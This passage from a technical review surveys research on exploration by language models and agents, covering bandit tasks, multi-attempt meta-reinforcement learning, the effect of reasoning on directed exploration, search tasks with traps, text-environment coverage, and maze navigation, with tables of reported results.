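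Lin, Bai and Mei proved in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) that transformers can carry out LinUCB and Thompson sampling, and that this kind of training can find such algorithms given enough suitable data. Language models' poor exploration is therefore not a limit of the transformer architecture. But these methods need either a learning algorithm to copy or a known best action for every training task, and a task such as server repair may have neither.

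In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by having a language model produce its own training examples. Llama 3.1 8B played ten kinds of game, including Twenty Questions, Battleship and Wordle, usually 20 times per task and at a high temperature for variety. For each task, the researchers paired the quickest success with a failed or much slower run. They trained the model first to imitate the successes, then to prefer the better run in each pair. Training on about 22,500 runs raised its average success rate by 47% relative to the original rate.

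To test transfer, the researchers left one kind of game out of the training each time. In the bandit version, the model had 20 tries and then had to name the best arm. Its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% after training only on the other games. Exploring did not lower the score in this version, since only the final answer counted, so the result does not show that the model would balance exploration against reward. In some games, including the bandit, the researchers counted an answer in the wrong format as a failure, so part of the gain may come from following instructions better. On Mastermind, a code-guessing game, the model hardly improved unless it had trained on that game.

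### Credit for a useful failure

Most reinforcement learning for agents rewards each attempt at a task separately, so a failed attempt earns nothing even if it reveals how to succeed next time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, changed the reward to cover up to three attempts at the same task. The record of earlier attempts stays in the prompt, along with notes the model writes after each failure. (They call each attempt an episode, but with a shared history the three together form one episode in the sense used here.)

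If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the rewards of the three attempts, the first attempt receives credit for

g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃.

In Minesweeper, for example, hitting a mine ends the attempt but also reveals where the mine is. If the model clears the board on its second attempt, the first attempt earns 0.6 of the second attempt's reward.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way and compared it with the best of several ordinary training methods, using the same number of training attempts for each. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of tasks the model failed at first but solved on a later attempt.

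| Task and training | Solved in 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 | First failures solved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minesweeper, ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% | 6% |
| Minesweeper, three attempts | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% | 54% |
| Online shopping, ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 7% |
| Online shopping, three attempts | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% | 66% |
| Sokoban, ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% | 4% |
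| Sokoban, three attempts | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% | 23% |

The abstract swaps the gains for two of the tasks. The detailed results give 19 points for Minesweeper and 14 for shopping.

After the new training, the model did worse on its first attempt in two of the three tasks and much better on later attempts, as one would expect if it had learned to use the first attempt to gather information. The untrained model seems to have gained nothing from its written notes. In Minesweeper, its success rate rose from 5.5% to 9.8% over three attempts with notes, about as much as when it simply tried again (4.5% to 8.6%).

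Some of the improvement may come from variety. Ordinary training made the model repeat nearly the same moves in every attempt, while training over three attempts preserved more variety, and varied attempts succeed more often even if the model learns nothing from earlier ones. Researchers could test this directly by hiding the earlier attempts from the trained model and measuring how far its success falls. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, also provides weaker evidence than Minesweeper because the whole board is visible from the start, so a second attempt may succeed through better planning rather than new information.

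### How far the skill transfers

The same model did better than the ordinarily trained one on related tasks it had not practised. After training on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation, it completed 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object and 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the ordinarily trained model. These tasks use the same rooms, objects and commands as the training tasks, so they are fairly similar to what the model had practised.

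Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, studied transfer between less similar tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors, again with three attempts per task, and rewarded it for the number of successful attempts. They then tested it on Mastermind and on a maze in which it saw only its immediate surroundings. The table gives the success rate on the third attempt.

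| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary, one attempt at a time | 45% | 21% |
| Three attempts | 55% | 59% |

Each test had 256 tasks, so the six-point fall in Mastermind after ordinary training could be chance, but the rise to 59% could not. In Mastermind, as in Wordle, the player guesses a hidden sequence and learns how close each guess was, so the model may have reused a method for this type of puzzle. The maze is less like the training games, but ordinary training had already produced most of the gain there.

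In the maze runs, after a failed first attempt, the untrained model visited 1.6 new places on its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the ordinarily trained model and 4.7 for the model trained over three attempts. Evidently, the models did not need a reward that covered several attempts to learn to leave a failed route.

A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model, on the average of the two tests. This comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because Lin and colleagues reported results for the version from the point in training when its third attempts went best. They limited the tests to three short attempts, with at most nine moves each in the maze, because longer histories would not fit in the prompt. It is not known whether the skill would last through hundreds of steps.

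### Prompted models and trained agents

Most of the failures in earlier sections come from general-purpose models that received only a prompt. Agents trained on multi-step tasks can behave very differently, and their behavior can't be reliably predicted from that of a larger model without that training. In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two simple games. On one of them, Frozen Lake, it outperformed a 72-billion-parameter model by 50%.

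Training on multi-step tasks can improve an agent's ability to learn during a run, but it also adds stored responses that make such learning unnecessary, so better results after training can come from either. A model that practised Frozen Lake may have stored a good way to play it, as the Gemma model did with Tic-tac-toe. A server agent trained on thousands of failed installations could likewise have a stored response to the error.

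A model can sometimes benefit from its record without training. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave agents a series of related tasks in the same environment, such as a code repository or a database. The best method of keeping earlier experience in the prompt raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%, more than either of two methods that updated the weights on the same experience. The tasks had a common structure, so facts from one could help directly with the next.

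In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), training small models to estimate probabilities more accurately did not necessarily improve their decisions. Training them on decisions improved their choices but did not make their estimates more accurate.

Recent agents still commit early in some long tasks. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses frontier agents that had ten hours to improve a small language model by training it. The agents carried out their plans reliably, but each settled on its usual strategy before it had any experimental results and rarely reconsidered it. The researchers switched one run on each of three benchmarks to a different strategy partway through, and the results showed that a better strategy had been available.

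## What reasoning before each choice changes

Besides training, letting a model reason before each choice can make it explore better. The only prompt that led GPT-4 to explore well in 2024 included written reasoning, but the Gemma 2 models still left arms untried when they reasoned in writing. Reasoning models make a fuller test of its effect possible. Reasoning could help a model work out which option looks best, decide which one to test next, or both.

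### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists who study people in bandit tasks distinguish two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, a person picks an option because its value is uncertain, as UCB does. In random exploration, a person sometimes picks an option that looks worse because their choices are noisy, regardless of how much they already know about it.

A single choice can't show which kind was at work, but a pattern over many choices can. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, estimated both kinds with a standard choice model. It assumes that the chance of picking arm k is proportional to

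exp(β × [Q + φS + ρL]).

Q is the estimated average reward of the arm, and S is the uncertainty of that estimate. L is 1 if the arm was the previous choice and 0 otherwise, so ρ measures the tendency to repeat a choice. A β of zero means purely random choices, and a large β means almost always picking the arm with the highest score. A low β therefore indicates random exploration, while a φ above zero indicates directed exploration because it raises the scores of arms with more uncertain estimates.

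A fixed learning rule calculates Q and S from the recorded rewards, and a fitting procedure finds the β, φ and ρ that best account for the choices. Suppose machine A has an estimated average of 6 after four tries, and machine B has an estimated average of 4 after one. In the simpler of the two tasks below, S would be about 1.6 for A and 3.0 for B. With the values fitted to humans (β = 0.44 and φ = 1.08), and ignoring repetition, the chance of picking B is 45%. Without the uncertainty bonus, it is 29%, and halving β while still leaving out the bonus raises it to 39%.

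Both changes make B more likely. Once B has also been tried four times, however, the bonus is the same for both machines, so the chance of picking B with the bonus drops back to 29%, while the noisier chooser still picks B 39% of the time.

When the learner is a language model, a low β can mean poor arithmetic instead of random exploration. The rule calculates Q correctly from the record, so a model that misreads its record will seem to choose at random, even if it always picks the arm it thinks is best.

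### Ten rounds with two machines

Zhang and colleagues used existing data from 45 people who had each played 20 games of ten rounds with two slot machines. The machines' average payoffs differed from game to game but stayed fixed within a game. Three ordinary models either answered at once or were invited to think out loud. Two reasoning models played with little or no reasoning and then with a lot. Each model played 300 games per condition, with the raw history in its prompt.

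The arrows in the table run from less reasoning to more.

| Agent | β | φ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | 13.5 → 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | 11.0 → 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | 10.9 → 16.6 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | 11.9 → 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | 19.7 → 15.7 |
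| Humans | 0.44 | 1.08 | 11.3 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 14.7 |

Reasoning made all five models less random and more inclined to pick the uncertain machine. With reasoning, every model except GPT-4o-mini reached or passed the human level of directed exploration. Changing the temperature had no such effect. The prompt told the models they were "a real human agent", which may have encouraged them to imitate people, but this line was in the prompt both with and without reasoning.

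Although exploration became more directed, regret rose in three of the five models. Zhang and colleagues note that the differences amount to about one wrong choice per game. Ten rounds leave little time to benefit from an extra test. When they extended the games to 300 rounds, reasoning lowered regret, and the models with the most advanced reasoning performed nearly as well as UCB.

They also measured how quickly each model's exploration faded, using a different model of choice in which the noise added to an arm's average shrinks as 1/(n + 1)^α after n tries. The best rate in theory is α = 0.5. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had an α near zero, so they went on choosing about as randomly as at the start. Reasoning raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's α from 0.29 to 0.39. The estimate for o3-mini was above 0.5, which means it settled too early, despite its large bonus for uncertainty in the short games.

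### Four machines whose payoffs drift

The other task lasted 300 rounds and had four machines, whose average payoffs started at 20, 40, 60 and 80. In every round, each average moved 1.6% of the way toward 50 and also changed by a small random amount. The best machine's expected lead over the others therefore halved in about 42 rounds, and a learner that kept choosing that machine would soon miss better payoffs elsewhere. The human data came from 31 people, and each model played 15 games per condition.

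| Agent | φ | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −7.98 → −10.46 | 3,599 → 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −6.06 → −2.76 | 3,686 → 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −4.42 → −3.46 | 3,089 → 1,678 |
| o3-mini | −6.56 → −4.19 | 3,064 → 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.19 → −2.93 | 2,551 → 1,551 |
| Humans | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| UCB | −9.98 | 2,308 |

Here reasoning cut regret by 31% to 59%, but φ stayed far below zero in every model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to explore in a directed way when the environment changed, and that people adapted better.

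UCB's result makes that conclusion less certain. UCB adds an explicit bonus for uncertainty, yet the choice model gives it one of the most negative values of φ in the table. This is probably because the choice model treats a machine as more uncertain the longer it goes unpicked, since its payoff may have drifted. UCB assumes fixed payoffs, so it treats a machine as well known once it has tried it often. A negative φ can therefore come from a learner that doesn't account for changing payoffs, as well as from one that avoids uncertainty. The prompt said only that the machines gave "uncertain rewards over time", so the models had to infer the drift from the rewards. Like UCB, they picked the apparently best machine most consistently around round 50 and less consistently after that.

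The human estimate of φ also depends heavily on the choice model. If that model leaves out the tendency to repeat a choice, the estimate drops from 0.88 to 0.16, with a margin of error about as large as the new estimate. The language models' φ values remain strongly negative either way, so the difference between them and people is real, but people may not have been seeking out uncertain machines very much.

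Some models performed about as well as humans despite this difference. Zhang and colleagues write that humans had the lowest regret, but Gemini 2.0 Flash with written reasoning had a regret of 1,504, compared with 1,509 for humans. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, a model that always reasons, were within 45 points of the humans. These gaps are small relative to the standard errors, which are all above 120. The models may have done well by switching when their current machine began to pay less, which doesn't require favoring uncertain machines.

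An agent whose usual install command starts to fail gets the same kind of signal, because the change affects the option it is using. If the blocked site later comes back online, the agent will find out only by retrying a command it has given up on. That takes exploration, and the models in this task seldom returned to options they had neglected.

### Choosing evidence and drawing conclusions from it

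In a bandit task, each choice both tests an option and acts on what the model has concluded so far, so it is hard to tell whether a model chose the wrong tests or drew the wrong conclusion from them. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the others show red or green equally often. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. The presses earn nothing, and up to three of the buttons may be unavailable in each round.

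The best possible player names the right button in 67.8% of games. To measure why a player falls short of this, Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often an ideal reasoner would have named the right button using the evidence that player collected. The difference between 67.8% and the ideal reasoner's score is the loss from choosing evidence poorly, and the rest of the player's shortfall is the loss from drawing poor conclusions.

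Forty-six people completed 100 games each. They lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy through their choice of evidence and 5.8 through their conclusions. Models using extended reasoning lost more through their choice of evidence (5.1 points) than through their conclusions (2.9 points). The best of these models, GPT-5-mini, was right about as often as the humans, who scored around 61%.

Eight of the models played with both little and extended reasoning. Extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor conclusions by 10.9 points on average and the loss from poor choice of evidence by 3.0. At its high setting, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before choosing what to press and 2,000 to 5,000 before the final answer. So, at least in this model, the smaller improvement in choosing evidence wasn't due to less reasoning at that stage.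 Some models tried to press unavailable buttons, which the human players' screen did not allow, but excluding those games changed the result little.

The best strategy in this game is always to press the available button most likely to be the biased one. One red result raises a button's probability of being biased from 25% to 37.5%. Pressing it again raises that to 52% if the result is red and lowers it to 11% if it is green, so a second press is a strong test of that button. A model that spread its presses over the buttons it knew least about would do worse, so choosing evidence poorly here is not the same as doing too little directed exploration. Guiomar and colleagues show that GPT-5 with little reasoning pressed buttons almost without regard to its evidence. It did better with extended reasoning, but after 15 rounds the button it pressed had only a 61% probability of being the biased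 one, whereas the button it finally named had 80%.

They also examined gpt-oss-20b's internal activity during a game in which the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then button A. With little reasoning, the activity stayed close to the model's usual pattern for choosing C throughout the game, but with a lot of reasoning it moved to the pattern for A from round 14 onward. This is a correlation from a single game, but it fits the broader finding that reasoning helps models give later evidence its proper weight.

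### Reading a record that no table can summarize

The advantage in drawing conclusions has limits. GPT-5-mini's perfect score at picking the best arm from a raw history came from a plain bandit, where comparing five averages is enough. Harris and Slivkins also tested models on contextual bandits, in which numbers on a screen affected each button's reward. The history showed the reward every button would have given in every round, so the models didn't need to explore and only had to predict the best button for a new set of numbers.

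In the task with two buttons and two numbers, the GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but a simple linear regression did better than all of them. The comparison favored the regression because the payoffs were linear and the models were not told this. Harris and Slivkins therefore added a task with descriptions of a room, actions such as eating the food or leaving, and nonlinear payoffs. The regression chose correctly only 70% of the time on this task, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did worse.

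Running code was sometimes a good substitute for longer reasoning. A code interpreter let GPT-4 overtake GPT-5.2 on the small numerical task, but it raised the experiment's cost from a few dollars to about $70 and its running time from five minutes to over six hours. On the room task, GPT-4o with the interpreter performed worst of all the versions tested.

Shortening the history also helped in the numerical tasks. One method showed the model only the past rounds most similar to the current one. Others grouped similar rounds and gave an average for each group. With a history of 4,000 rounds, far too long for GPT-4's prompt, these methods let it choose correctly about 80% to 90% of the time. When GPT-4 also reasoned in writing, the range fell to about 60% to 85%, so reasoning does not always help a model interpret the history. On a harder task with five buttons and five numbers, GPT-4o chose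 correctly only about 60% of the time with the best method. Harris and Slivkins did not run the GPT-5 models on tasks this large because they were too slow or too expensive.

Numerical methods can compete with language models even when the inputs are text. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) used a separate program to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and gave the embeddings to LinUCB and similar algorithms. On the bank questions that Monea and colleagues had used, these algorithms often matched or beat methods built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, at a fraction of the cost. A simple learner can therefore achieve much of what a language model gains from feedback on such questions, provided that the embeddings already capture the meaning of the text.

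The language models were more useful when the reward depended on judging a text. Berdica and colleagues had a model predict each option's reward several times, then added the spread of the predictions to their average as a UCB-style bonus. On a film-recommendation task with rewards based on features of the text, one version of this method had a regret of 2.6, compared with 10.2 for LinUCB and 11.5 for a model that chose directly. When the reward was a simple linear function of numbers, LinUCB had a regret of 36.6, while the model that chose directly had 190, not far below the 256 for random choice.

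Berdica and colleagues turn this into a two-step rule. They recommend a language model when the reward depends on judgements about meaning that text similarity can't capture. If that is unclear, they suggest running LinUCB on embeddings of increasing length, which takes little compute, and choosing LinUCB if its accuracy levels off near the language model's. The rule is based on fairly small models that wrote no long reasoning, so stronger ones might be worth using more often.

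### Proposing options worth trying

Language models have a clearer advantage when the list of options is very long and each option has a meaning that the model can use. Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick 10 or 19 of 1,682 films for a user, then ran UCB for 1,000 rounds to learn which of those picks the user liked. With 10 films, the total reward averaged 735 for Mistral-7B's picks and 672 for Qwen2.5's, compared with 570 for a random selection. With 19 films, both models scored between 675 and 679, compared with 617 for one random film from each genre.

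They found the same with titles for scientific papers. GPT-4o read an abstract and suggested up to five titles, and the reward was the similarity between a suggestion and the real title. For papers on general relativity, five suggestions gave an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for a method that retrieved titles of other papers. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4o, which could write a title to fit the abstract, while the retrieval method could only reuse existing ones. But GPT-4o can't have remembered the real titles, because the papers were newer than its training data.

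This ability is different from managing uncertainty about known options. The model makes its suggestions before it has seen any rewards, using what it learned in training about films or papers. UCB then does all the testing, record-keeping and narrowing down. In the server example, a model might suggest a mirror site, a local disk and an older version of the library. If one of them works at once, that shows the model knows a lot about servers, but not that it can weigh mixed results and decide which remedy to try again.

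Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, studied a task in which the same kind of knowledge helps. In the game Little Alchemy 2, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make new ones. Only about 1.3% of the possible pairs produce anything, so trying untested pairs at random rarely works. In 500 attempts, the reasoning model o1 found 177 elements, compared with an average of 42 for humans, 35 for GPT-4o, and 25 and 9 for two Llama 3.1 models.

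Pan and colleagues compared each player's choices with how seldom the player had used an element and with how many further discoveries the element was likely to lead to, which they call empowerment. The element "human", for example, leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one. The ordinary models mostly chose elements they had seldom used and gave almost no weight to empowerment, whereas o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the ordinary models try more new pairs, but those pairs were no more promising.

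The title's claim about thinking too fast rests on measurements inside the larger Llama model, which processes its input in 80 successive layers. Signals related to novelty and to the model's choice were strongest in the first two layers, while a signal related to empowerment was strongest in layer 72. Pan and colleagues infer that the model settles on a choice before it has worked out which elements are promising. This inference is doubtful, because the output depends on all the layers and an early signal that correlates with a choice need not be the decision. Their own intervention also counts against it, because the model relied on empowerment even less when they switched off the late empowerment signal, so that signal must have been affecting its choices.

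o1's success is also hard to attribute to reasoning alone. Pan and colleagues could not turn off its reasoning, and it may have known more about the game, whose recipes could well appear in its training text. Zhang and colleagues compared the same model with more and less reasoning, which is better evidence that reasoning changes exploration.

### Models of 2026

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *Semantic Bandits*, the August 2026 test of misleading arm names, used newer but small models. *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026) reports favourable results for larger ones, including Claude Opus 5, but on optimization problems rather than bandits.

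*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) is closer to a bandit task. It tested how five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol from September 2026, the newest, distributed noisy measurements among options before making a final pick. The prompt didn't mention measurement error or the possibility of repeating a measurement. The paper divides each model's shortfall into an exploration loss and a selection loss. These two losses and the value of the final pick add up to about 8.76 for every model in the table, so presumably the exploration loss is what the model lost by never measuring better options, and the selection loss is what it lost by picking the wrong option among those it measured.

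| Model | Exploration loss | Selection loss | Value of final pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.02 | 0.12 | 7.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.02 | 7.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.16 | 7.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.38 | 7.69 |

All four models lost more by missing good options than by choosing badly among the ones they had measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least from missing good options, but it lost nearly all of that advantage in its final pick and finished level with a much smaller model from 2025. The models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and GPT-6.1 Sol used no reasoning on at least half of its calls. The results are therefore evidence that newer models still explore poorly when they answer quickly, but they don't show how well the same models would do with time to reason.

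## Exploration in games, mazes and search tasks

In a bandit, an agent can try any option in any round. In a task with states, an action can also change the agent's situation and therefore what it can try next. For example, the server agent can list the files on a local disk only after connecting the disk.

In these tasks, an agent may have to take several steps to reach useful information. Suppose a corridor has ten doors, each with two buttons, and a wrong press sends the agent back to the start. An agent that presses buttons at random gets through all ten doors about once in 2^10 = 1,024 attempts, whereas it could try every arm of a twenty-armed bandit in twenty rounds. The agent also has to keep track of where it has been and what each action did there, because a table of average rewards can't summarize such a task.

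### Three search tasks with traps

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search tasks in which an easily found early option can distract the agent from a much better one. The agent has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best value available. A poor result uses up one query but does not lower the score, so exploration is penalized less than in a bandit.

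In HillSearch, the agent names a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve at that point. The curve has seven hills of height 5 or less and one very narrow hill of height 20.

TreeSearch has six gateways that lead to long chains of nodes, and the agent can query only nodes next to those it already knows. Three of the gateways are traps. A trap gateway is worth 2 points and a good one 1, but the next node is worth 3 points behind a trap and 5 behind a good gateway. The good chains then rise by 4 points per step to 45, while the traps end at about 16. An agent could query all six gateways and the first node behind each, and still reach the end of a good chain within 22 queries.

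In MaxSatSearch, the agent sets 15 switches and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of them are copies of one condition, which requires four particular switches to be in the right positions. Getting three of the four right earns nothing, so the agent gets no hint that it is close. A random setting meets this condition one time in 16.

JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with a simple program for each task. In HillSearch, the program spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. In MaxSatSearch, it tries random settings for the first half of its queries, then changes one switch at a time. In TreeSearch, it picks nodes at random but favours those whose parent has a high value. The table gives the average scores with 48 queries.

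| Model | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-nano, reasoning | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
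| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Every model scored below the simple program on every task. Reasoning did not reliably help, and in HillSearch it lowered the scores of two of the three models tested with and without it. However, GPT-5 ran only at its minimal reasoning setting, and Qwen3-8B could write at most 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The table covers one instance of each task, but tests on 50 instances per task showed the same overall pattern.

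### One failed search

JafariRaviz and colleagues plot a HillSearch run in which Qwen2.5-7B missed the narrow hill. The model spread its first six queries across the range, then made the other 42 near the tops of low hills. The narrow hill is higher than the tallest low hill only within about 0.13 of its peak, or roughly 2.5% of the range. Six random queries would hit this stretch about one time in seven, while 48 evenly spaced queries would be about 0.2 apart, so at least one would hit it.

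The average scores suggest that such runs were typical for this model. A run that finds only the tallest of the low hills scores about 0.24. If every run found either that hill or the narrow one, Qwen2.5-7B's average of 0.33 would mean that it found the narrow hill in about one run in eight, about as often as six random queries would. By the same estimate, GPT-5 found it in over 60% of its runs and the simple program in 96%.

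In a failed TreeSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B entered a trap and followed the chain to its end, regardless of the values it found. An agent that picked gateways at random and always followed the chain to its end would average roughly 0.7 with 48 queries, close to the scores of most of the models.

### Restarts and summaries

Extra queries barely helped Qwen2.5-7B in HillSearch, where it scored 0.30 with 36 queries and 0.33 with 48. JafariRaviz and colleagues therefore divided the 48 queries among separate runs, each starting with an empty history, and kept the best result. This usually helped, although in theory it gives no advantage because a single run could make all the same queries. With four runs of 12 queries each, Qwen2.5-7B's score rose to 0.66 in HillSearch, 0.96 in TreeSearch and 0.63 in MaxSatSearch. GPT-5's score rose to 0.94 in TreeSearch but hardly changed in the other two tasks.

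Splitting a long run into shorter independent runs helps if a model makes poor use of the later part of a run. Suppose a long run succeeds 30% of the time and a run half as long succeeds 24% of the time. The chance that at least one of two short runs succeeds is 1 − 0.76² = 42%. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that, when the chance of success grows more and more slowly with the number of queries, splitting helps as long as success is rare and stops helping once it is common.

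The gain in TreeSearch doesn't require the model to explore better. Twelve queries are just enough to reach the end of a good chain, so four runs that each followed the first chain they entered would average about 0.95. Even a model that can't recognize a trap could improve, because the restart takes it out of the trap.

The other remedy replaced the history with a summary several times during the run. With the best summary frequency for each task, Qwen2.5-7B's scores rose to 0.62, 0.82 and 0.66. But the HillSearch summary also lists the unexplored gaps and includes a question about whether the search is stuck near a local maximum, so, as with summaries in bandits, it provides some of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have to do itself.

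### Exploring without a task

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured exploration separately from task success. They gave agents no goal except to learn as much as they could about a text environment in up to 100 steps. The three environments were ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, a simulation of school experiments; and TextCraft, where players gather materials and combine them by hidden recipes. For each environment, a program listed places, objects and possible actions. Coverage is the percentage of this list that the agent discovered.

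The last column of the table shows how useful the exploration was. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to an untrained Qwen3-4B before it attempted a task, and measured the change in its success rate.

| Explorer | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 11.2% | 15.4% | 11.3% | 12.6% | −1.2 |
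| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 32.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 38.7% | 57.6% | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only completed tasks raised Qwen3-4B's average success rate from 23.4% to 73.9%, but lowered its coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Coverage fell partly because the agents, which could stop at any point, stopped earlier. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B's average run shrank from 88 steps to 43, and in one example run from ALFWorld, a model trained on tasks stopped after a single step. Such a model may explore little because it has no goal, so low coverage doesn't prove that it can't gather information when a task requires it.

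The task-trained agent's behaviour in failed tasks is stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues report that it had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and an error-recovery rate of zero. One run ended with the agent sending the same command to cool a mug five times. The command failed each time because the agent wasn't at the fridge.

Ye and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of training, with one run rewarded for coverage for every five rewarded for completing a task. In failed tasks, repeated actions fell to 24.9% and error recovery rose to 20.1%. Qwen3-4B's overall success rate rose from 73.9% to 77.2%, and to 79.5% when it could explore before each task. The mixed training also made the model more robust in households where objects had been moved or actions had different requirements. But exploring before each task took extra steps, and rewarding coverage requires a list of what there is to discover,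 which most real environments don't have.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, covered almost 90% without the researchers' training. Its prompt included instructions to explore systematically and to trust its observations over its expectations, so the result shows that it could explore when asked, but not that it would explore during a task without being told to.

### A maze seen through a small window

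In a maze, the map can show an agent what it hasn't explored. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability*, Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte (2026) tested nine models on text maps of 19 by 21 cells. Each move revealed the five-by-five square around the agent, and those cells stayed visible on the map. The agent had up to 400 moves to reveal the whole map. The table gives the average share of the map revealed over 13 runs with no worked examples in the prompt.

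| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 99.5% | 59% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 99% | 63% |
| The other six models | 30–53% | 16–42% | 16–43% |
| Random moves | 54% | 46% | 36% |

The other six models all did worse than random moves on the first two layouts, and five did on the third. They tended to move up and right, so they got stuck in corners and repeated the same moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred.

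The set-up made such loops hard to escape. The prompt contained only the current and previous maps, so a model moving around a fully revealed area saw almost the same prompt at every step and had no record that it was going in circles. Sandfuchs and colleagues kept the prompt short because longer histories had also led to looping in their trials. Their test therefore measures how well a model picks a move from a map more than how well it learns from a long history.

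DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model but revealed only about 43% of each layout, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the three good results. All three successful models come from OpenAI, and Sandfuchs and colleagues think these models may have been trained on related tasks.

GPT-5's success in mazes also doesn't carry over to choices with noisy outcomes. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had it pass arithmetic questions to one of two partners, which were right 60% and 50% of the time. It often settled on one partner within a few rounds, sometimes the worse one. Telling these partners apart takes many rounds, whereas a single look is enough to learn what is in a maze cell.

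### Posterior sampling with three language models

In *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, Arumugam and Griffiths let an existing algorithm control the exploration and used language models for its individual steps. The algorithm, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, extends Thompson sampling to tasks with states. It draws a complete hypothesis about where each action leads and what it earns, rather than just a value for each arm, and acts on that hypothesis for a whole episode (one attempt at the task). Keeping one hypothesis for the episode lets the agent go several steps toward something uncertain instead of turning back halfway.

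Their version works as follows.

1. The researchers write a description of what the agent knows about the task and how uncertain it is.
2. One language model reads the description and proposes a hypothesis that fits it.
3. Another model chooses actions for the whole attempt as if the hypothesis were true.
4. A third model updates the description using the actions and their results, and the procedure returns to step 2.

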